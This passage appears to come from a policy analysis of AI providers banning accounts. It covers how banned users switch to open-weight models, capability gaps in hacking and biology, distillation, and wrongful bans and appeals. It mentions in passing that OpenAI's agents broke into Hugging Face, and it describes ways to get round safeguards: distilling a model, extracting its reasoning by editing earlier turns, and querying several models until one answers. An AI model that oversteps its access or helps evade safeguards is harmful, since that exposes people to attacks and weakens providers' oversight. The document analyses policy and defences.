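Many operators don't need to switch because they already use several models. The Chinese studio behind the deceptive dating apps had Claude write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A smaller model from another provider gave suggested replies to the real people the studio had hired, and a third model edited the profile pictures. Anthropic told the other providers what it had found. If it had only banned the studio's accounts, the studio would have had to replace just one part of a system that already used several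 suppliers.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the operations it disrupted were increasingly using several models. One group that wrote phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether the group went ahead. It also could not confirm a claim by the user linked to Chinese law enforcement that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, an image-recognition model.

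Running a model locally also keeps the work secret. OpenAI learned about that operation's tactics and staffing because the user had pasted its status reports into ChatGPT. Police units and spies may therefore prefer local models whether or not they are banned from hosted ones, and not all of their local use is a substitute for hosted models they have lost.

### How far behind open-weight models are

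Researchers usually express the gap as time, by finding when a hosted model first matched an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best hosted model open to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

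The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an average over a longer period is more informative than the gap on any single date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the model's files on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average at four months for early 2026.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares hosted and open-weight models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. Mozilla puts Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The length that hosted models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, and open-weight models reach the same length about 4.4 months later. Hosted models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long, so when the best hosted model manages 12 hours, the best open-weight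 one manages about seven.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also found that open-weight models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, they would catch up with hosted models in about 11 months. That projection extrapolates a long way from a short trend, and some of the open-weight models' speed may come from copying hosted models, which can bring them close but is unlikely to put them ahead.

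Some tests make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose.

Two government bodies have measured how well open-weight models can hack. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and then on a simulated attack on a company's network. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven on the attack. The equivalent gap in 2025 was six to ten months. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards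 and Innovation (CAISI), also compared GLM-5.2 with hosted models in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). By October GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with hosted models for Epoch AI.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Average, early 2026 | 4 |
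| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking, long attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The hacking gap may have widened again between July and October, but the tests differ too much to tell.

### Which tasks need the best model

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a hosted model then on public sale, are a better guide than a gap in months to how much worse a banned user's substitute will be.

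| Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 as a share of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 96% |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.0 | 94% |
| Fixing reported bugs in well-known software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 93% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 56% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 53% |
| Building an attack on a known flaw | 21.4 | 40.7 | 53% |

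The free model is nearly as good on the first three tasks but scores about half as high on the last three. The language test is private, so Zhipu could not have trained on it, which may partly explain the low score. Scores near 100 also hide differences, because neither model has much room to do better.

These shares can serve as a proxy for the substitute's quality in the earlier model of returning, switching and stopping. Suppose the same invented user pays 50 for a new account. If the substitute is 95% as good, the user switches once accounts last less than nine days, but if it is 53% as good, the user keeps returning until accounts last only about a day and a half. So when few banned users return to a provider, the reason may be good substitutes rather than effective bans.

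Propaganda hardly needs a good model. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that wrote posts for Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main channel. One request produced seven short posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most viewed post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. The same model wrote both, so the audience mattered far more than the writing. Losing the larger X account would probably have hurt the operation more than losing ChatGPT.

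Scammers can also get around revocation by switching models. One network, which OpenAI traced to Cambodia, posed as law firms offering to recover money for fraud victims. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, a task that an open-weight model can also do.

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its models had mainly saved time for the hackers it caught and had given them no new capabilities. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing lone attackers who ran campaigns against many victims at once, which would have required a skilled team a year earlier. Software that coordinates such attacks is now free to download, so a banned attacker may have to replace only the model.

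How well an open-weight model can replace a revoked one depends on the difficulty of the attack. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing. The best hosted models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

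Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models completed it six and seven times. Someone with their own copy of Kimi K3 can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance, seven attempts give about an even chance of success and 22 give a 90% chance. But one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and failed attempts on a real network may raise an alarm.

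These comparisons understate how useful open-weight models are to a criminal. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack the institutes set. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks, although it refused most openly malicious requests.

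Some serious attacks no longer need the best model. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to examine security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the browser's code but had not yet sent to users. A published fix reveals the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Sending out the updates sooner would have prevented this, but banning hackers from hosted models would not have.

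### Biology

Open-weight models refuse far fewer dangerous questions about biology than hosted models do. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, asked 52 models 542 questions written by specialists. Models should refuse 249 of the questions from anyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the other 144, which are harmless, for everyone. The most cautious hosted models refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

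SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on hosted models offer little practical security if capable, permissive models are free. That depends on whether the free models' answers are correct, and BioTIER counts only refusals. CAISI's biology test also didn't measure accuracy, only how readily and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered. SecureBio says hosted models lead by around four months, but this seems to describe general ability. Measuring the lead in biology would show much more about what a banned user loses.

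The evidence that AI helps people do dangerous biology has become stronger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a small, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. An exercise by RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI in how workable they were. Later results from laboratory tasks are mixed, but in a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, against 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. Revoking people's access to models prevented little harm when the models gave little help, but now that they give more, the quality of the open-weight model people can switch to matters more.

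A user can also try several hosted models in turn. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind the test, counts how many dangerous questions someone could get answered this way using the leading models. Suppose five models each refuse 90% of such questions, independently of one another. All five would refuse only 59% (0.9⁵), so the user would get an answer to 41%. If each refused 98%, the user would get an answer to about 10%. Real models tend to refuse the same questions, so trying several would yield fewer answers than this, but one lax provider can still answer questions that the other four refuse.

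### How distillation builds a substitute

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger "teacher" model a large number of questions, stores the answers and trains its own "student" model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Transcripts of the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn from them how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

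Banning a developer from a model stops it from collecting new answers but does not affect models it has already trained on earlier ones. Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Once a developer publishes a model trained this way, the original model's provider cannot remove the capabilities gained from that training. Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not carry over to such models.

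The provider therefore has to act before the developer has collected enough answers. DeepSeek obtained about 860,000 answers a day during its two weeks in July, and Alibaba obtained nearly 3 million on its busiest day. If a developer needed a hypothetical 10 million answers, collecting them would take 12 days at DeepSeek's rate and less than four at Alibaba's peak rate. Anthropic does not say how many answers a developer needs, but its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

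Some developers can get a model's outputs without an account. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Banning the users who had those conversations would not have recovered the transcripts.

Nobody has measured how much of open-weight models' progress comes from distillation, and Anthropic's account of it concerns its own competitors. Anthropic's research suggests that general reasoning carries over, so a student can become more capable in biology or hacking even if few of the teacher's answers concern those subjects. Yet The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on the hardest hacking tasks. Both could be true, because a teacher that refuses to build attacks supplies no examples of them, so the student would learn to reason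 well but get less practice at hacking.

If so, safeguards against hacking also weaken the substitute, which faster bans cannot do. Making distillation harder should weaken it too. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. From Fable 5.1 onward, Anthropic also stops new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to get the model to reveal its full reasoning.

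Zhipu's experience suggests that withholding a model's answers has a limited effect. Zhipu failed to get what it wanted from Fable, but its GLM-5.3 still became the best open-weight model at hacking, though it might have been better still with Fable's answers.

### Did excluding China feed demand for Chinese models?

There is no good estimate of how many users in excluded countries gave up on American models, or how many adopted domestic ones. The cases that Anthropic and OpenAI published show continued demand for American models.

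MiniMax's covert reselling service offered only American models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and not MiniMax's own. Anthropic thinks MiniMax built the service to collect training material, which would explain the choice, but the service still had to attract customers. The two propaganda groups that reached OpenAI's ChatGPT through VPNs also chose an American model.

Some people who chose a Chinese model got Claude instead, because DeepSeek, like Moonshot, secretly passed some customers' requests to it. One of the DeepSeek users was an IT worker handling data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry, and others were engineers building a system for a Chinese police force. A user of Moonshot's Kimi, whom Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, loaded surveillance footage of one person for analysis. Usage figures for Chinese models therefore overstate how far people had switched,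 and the exclusion failed to keep Claude from the users it was most meant to exclude.

Chinese developers have grown. Zhipu's revenue reached $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. Its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market debut in January 2026 to $65 billion by mid-July. But the doubling began years before Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-owned firms abroad in September 2025, and the ban's effect would be hard to find in annual figures.

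That extension offers a way to measure the effect. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore lost its access to Claude, while a similar company there with different owners kept it. Comparing which models the two kinds of company used before and after September 2025 would show whether the rule moved customers to Chinese suppliers, to other American ones or to resellers. Like the European immobiliser mandate, the rule did not depend on how much each company wanted the product.

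### Does revocation matter if the substitute is free?

Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond what the user could do with the next best one. By that standard, banning a user from a hosted model prevents only the extra harm they would have done with it compared with a substitute. For spam, that extra harm is small.

Price doesn't deter users from switching either, and a criminal who switches may save money. AISI compared the cost of short hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

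A ban can even make matters worse by hiding misuse from the provider. Anthropic points out that AI providers see threats that governments do not, and that researchers inadvertently reveal useful secrets to Claude. The provider loses that information when a user moves to a private copy of an open-weight model, and if that model is as good as the hosted one, the ban prevents no misuse.

But the open-weight substitute always arrives later than the hosted model, and AISI regards the delay as time to prepare. If companies with early access to a new hosted model use it to find and fix 15% of their remaining security flaws every month, 52% of the flaws are left after four months and 32% after seven. An attacker who has to wait for the open-weight equivalent then has fewer flaws to exploit. The delay helps much less if the companies don't use it to fix flaws.

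Most people who switch can still be cut off. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so many users rent access to an open-weight model from a company that hosts it, and that company can ban them too.

Marginal risk is also a poor guide if every developer applies it separately. If five companies in turn release open-weight models that each add only 5% to what criminals can already do, criminals end up able to do 28% more (1.05⁵), though no single release looked dangerous. For the same reason, a hosted provider that relaxes its bans because free models are nearly as good makes it easier for others to justify weaker safeguards.

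Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, replies that attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. The Firefox result supports Papadatos, since the developers had already written the fixes but couldn't deliver them in time.

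The White House's voluntary review of cyber risk covers certain hosted models, but reportedly not open-weight ones. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

### Withholding a model instead

A provider that never releases a model to the public has no public accounts to revoke. Banned users can't return to it, and rivals can't distil it unless they get access through an approved customer. Anthropic sells Mythos only to selected customers. It reports that only one case of the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Mythos or Fable, and that case was distillation.

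That is weaker evidence for withholding than it looks. Fable is sold to the public, so its record reflects its safeguards more than restricted release. It also had little time to attract misuse, since Fable 5 came out in June and was offline for 18 days under the US government's order. The public could use it for only about two of the nine months. Some misuse from the summer may still have been under investigation or gone unnoticed. Mythos's record comes from far fewer users.

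Withholding a model works best when it is well ahead of everything on sale. In CAISI's test of building attacks on known flaws, an early version of Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5, the best public model, scored 40.7. GPT-5.5 did better on the hacking puzzles, 70.5 to 65.6, and was almost level at rewriting programs. AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, so for some tasks a criminal who was refused Mythos could have bought an equivalent, provided GPT-5.5's safeguards didn't block the requests.

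## Who is harmed when access is cut off wrongly?

Mistaken bans harm honest users most, because they have no spare account and don't look for a reseller. AI providers make such mistakes regularly. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and the number of wrongful bans is probably higher because many people never appeal. There is little sign so far that phones are being blocked wrongly, although researchers have shown that it is possible.

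### False reports of stolen phones

When London's police asked Apple to block stolen phones on its servers, Apple worried that the person requesting a block might not be the owner. Apple's Gary Davis told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that more than 1,000 people a month try to impersonate its customers to get their data or delete their accounts, perhaps for blackmail. Darren Scates of the Metropolitan Police mentioned that a controlling partner might also misuse blocking.

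Vodafone had told the police that it saw no significant abuse of the British blacklist. That is second-hand evidence from one operator, and the blacklist is weaker than the block the police wanted, which would apply to a phone wherever it was.

A year after the hearing, *Insecurity of Lost/Stolen Phone Reporting Services* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) described six weaknesses in phones, carriers' reporting systems and the way carriers share their lists. *Security flaws could block devices from cellular networks* (Lorditch, 2026) explains the findings for Michigan State University, which led the research. Some carriers let customers report phones as lost or stolen even when those phones are not on their own contracts. The GSMA's recommended checks are voluntary, and no global standard requires proof of identity or ownership. Other carriers cannot easily spot a suspicious entry on the shared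 list, so one false report can spread from network to network.

The researchers demonstrated two attacks on working 4G and 5G networks. The first cut off the mobile connection that a home alarm uses when its Wi-Fi fails. Two American alarm companies, which together hold over 41% of the market, use vulnerable parts. The second attack, shown with a Samsung Galaxy Z Fold7, could block a new phone model around the time it goes on sale.

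These demonstrations don't contradict Vodafone, since Lorditch mentions no criminal who has used the attacks. But victims who thought a fault had caused the loss of service would not report abuse, so Vodafone might not hear of it.

The researchers want to keep lost-phone reporting and make it harder to misuse. They propose:

- more thorough testing of how well devices protect their IMEIs
- stronger identity checks on people who report a loss
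- several kinds of evidence that the phone belongs to the person reporting it
- tighter security rules for the GSMA's shared list.

The GSMA has passed the findings to its device security group.

Protecting IMEIs conflicts with another police request. Commander Conway wanted phones to display the IMEI so that officers who stop a suspected thief can link the phone to its owner. Google is working on an option to show it on the lock screen, but Android Authority (2026) points out that anyone who sees it there could falsely report the phone stolen. If carriers checked ownership properly, knowing the number would not be enough to do this.

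False reports also affect privacy. Under the June 2026 agreement, Apple can tell the police whether a phone reported stolen has tried to come back online. Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026) found no sign that Apple hands over contacts or location histories. But if the report was false, the police could still learn when and in which country an innocent person switched on a phone.

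Malwarebytes also warns that without a clear way to appeal, a false report could leave an innocent owner with a useless phone. Dion Price of Trustonic told the MPs that his company could unlock a phone anywhere within 30 seconds, and that customers usually have a number to ring. In a poll cited by the Metropolitan Police, 83% of 1,109 people backed the permanent blocking of stolen smartphones, but a block that nobody could undo would also permanently affect owners whose phones were never stolen.

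### What the ban counts show

Anthropic publishes its ban figures every six months. The latest are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earliest in the table are from *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal and reversal counts for late 2025 are as copied on *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page by the user campaign No AI Lockout. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversed, share of appeals | Reversed, share of bans |
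|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more generous, or one faulty batch of bans may account for many of the reversals. The totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. They also combine bans for harmful use with bans for other reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported country.

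The 42,000 reversals don't show that the other 99.6% of bans were correct, because about 11 million banned accounts never appealed. If those bans were mistaken as often as the ones people appealed, about 1.2 million were wrong. That is probably too many, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some innocent people don't appeal, and reviewers wrongly reject some who do. If one in five wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers recognised 80% of those mistakes, the 42,000 reversals would imply about 260,000 wrongful bans, or 2.3% of the total.

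OpenAI publishes no comparable table. Its *Trust & transparency* counts government requests and child-safety reports but not bans or appeals. OpenAI also reports moderation figures under the European Union's Digital Services Act. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, those figures cover only the EU and include warnings under suspensions, so they can't be used as a count of bans.

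### A detector that is right 99% of the time

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a million people use a model and 1,000 of them misuse it. A detector flags 99% of the misusers and clears 99% of everyone else.

| | Misusers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |

If the provider banned every flagged account, ten out of every 11 bans would hit an innocent person, because honest users outnumber misusers by 999 to one and 1% of honest users are flagged.

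If a tenth of those innocent people appealed and all of them won, the provider would reverse 999 bans, or 9% of the total, even though 91% of the bans were wrong. An outsider might conclude from the reversals that only 9% were wrong.

The result depends heavily on how common misuse is. If resellers ran 100,000 of the million accounts, the same detector would flag 99,000 of those and 9,000 honest ones, so 92% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic has found thousands of fraudulent accounts, so most of its bans may well be right. But once a provider removes the fake accounts, misuse is rarer among the remaining users, and a larger share of later flags will be mistakes.

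A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the detector's. A reviewer who is also right 99% of the time would leave 980 misusers and about 100 innocent people on the list. At ten minutes a case, the 10,980 reviews would take 1,830 hours, about a year's work for one person. In practice the errors overlap, because the detector and the reviewer can both mistake the same honest work for misuse.

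### People and firms cut off by mistake

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine fintech firm. Anthropic cited policy violations but did not name the rule, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident register, records that staff lost access to important workflows and data. Access returned after about 15 hours, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, and the suspension turned out to be a false positive.

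Belo could appeal only through a Google form. The company's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X, and his post spread widely. Other users replied that they had been filling in the same form for months without result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*.

A public following may speed up reinstatement. The same month, Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the popular AI agent software OpenClaw, and reinstated him within hours. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger's account for suspicious activity* (2026) reports that he had posted about the ban on X and that an Anthropic engineer had publicly offered to help.

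A less prominent, unconfirmed case involves an agricultural technology company with about 70 users. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee, alpinisme, says each user received a suspension email with a link to a personal appeal form. They realised that the ban covered the whole organisation only when they compared notes. Their administrators had received no warning, and the company was still waiting for a reply more than a day later.

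OpenAI also suspended some accounts wrongly because of a fault, as it acknowledged on its status page. The incident was on 5 June 2026 and took under three hours to fix, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). After restoring access, OpenAI still had to sort out the affected users' subscriptions and credits. On the company's forum, rvarella complained in *Account Deactivated* that OpenAI was refusing appeals after a similar bug. OpenAI confirmed in reply that a known issue had wrongly deactivated accounts and asked anyone still locked out to contact support.

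Governments can cause wider collateral damage. The American order of June 2026 was aimed at foreign nationals, but it cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 for 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies may have built such a model into internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, according to the German broadcaster DW, so the order did far less damage than it would have a year after release.

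### When a customer pays for someone else's misuse

Someone who reports a stolen phone has already lost the use of it, so blocking it does them no further harm. The owner of a stolen API key needs the provider to cancel it because the thief's use adds to the owner's bill, but cancelling it also stops the owner's own software. A shop whose customer-service assistant uses the key loses the assistant until someone installs a new key, and a firm that uses one key in 20 programs has to replace it in all 20.

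The harm is greater if the provider mistakes the thief's traffic for the customer's and bans the whole organisation, because the victim of the theft then loses access and has to prove that somebody else sent the requests. No well-documented case of this seems to be public. The nearest is *Account Deactivated in Error*, a British developer's appeal on OpenAI's forum. The developer ran apps built on OpenAI's models and suspected that the account was deactivated because some of the apps' users had connected from restricted countries. OpenAI had not confirmed the reason. The developer also lost a ChatGPT subscription bought for $200.

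Firms can limit this risk by giving each program its own key, so that the provider can cancel one without touching the rest.

### The case for acting first

In the 99% example, immediately banning every flagged account stops 990 misusers and cuts off 9,990 innocent people. The ban is justified only if the average misuser would otherwise do more than ten times as much harm as a wrongful ban does to an innocent user. Someone sending spam probably would not do that much harm, but someone building a chemical weapon easily would.

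Delaying a cutoff can also cause harm. Alibaba's accounts collected nearly 3 million of Claude's answers on their busiest day, so a week's notice would have let them collect about 20 million more at that rate.

A careful human reviewer can also make the wrong decision. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a user for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated the account, according to a lawsuit described in Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The next day a member of the safety team decided the suspension was a mistake and restored access. The user allegedly went on stalking his former girlfriend and used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports about her. A judge has since ordered that the account stay blocked. If the allegations are true, a count of wrongful suspensions based on reversals would mistakenly include this one.

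Speed is not enough in the most dangerous cases, though. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not refer the Tumbler Ridge killer to the police when it banned her first account.

The main argument against quick bans is that they are most effective against honest users. A firm that buys access under its own name stays locked out until the provider lifts the ban, but a reseller's customers may not notice one. Frequent mistakes would therefore do great harm to honest users while barely inconveniencing the operators the bans were meant to stop.

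### Making mistakes cheaper

A provider can act quickly and do less damage if it blocks as little as possible at first. It can withhold a single answer, cancel a key or pause an account while someone reviews it. A pause doesn't change how many innocent people the detector flags, but if each of them loses access for an hour rather than a month, the provider can justify acting on much weaker suspicion.

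Notice helps people who can fix the problem, such as a firm with a stolen key or a customer in the wrong region. But it also warns misusers, and a detailed explanation may help them avoid detection next time. Giving the reason at the moment of the block, instead of beforehand, avoids warning them early. Naming the rule without describing the evidence gives them less help in avoiding detection, and would still have left Belo better off.

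Appeals work only if someone reads them promptly. Reviewing the 398,000 appeals Anthropic received in six months would take about 74 full-time staff at ten minutes each, which a company of its size can afford. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. People on individual plans can still export their data after a ban for breaking the usage policy, so they don't lose their past work while they wait. In the EU, users can challenge some of OpenAI's decisions through an internal complaint process. The Digital Services Act also provides for settling disputes outside the company and the courts, so the company isn't the only judge of its own mistakes.

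Identity checks let an innocent person offer evidence as well as a denial. They work best when the suspicion is about who or where someone is, as with fake accounts and excluded countries. But they also link a real name to a record of private conversations, which some people have good reasons to avoid. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 620 for other data.

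Most of that burden falls on honest users if everyone has to prove their identity to get access. A provider could instead offer the identity check to flagged users as a way to avoid a ban. In the example, it would ask 10,980 people for a passport instead of a million.
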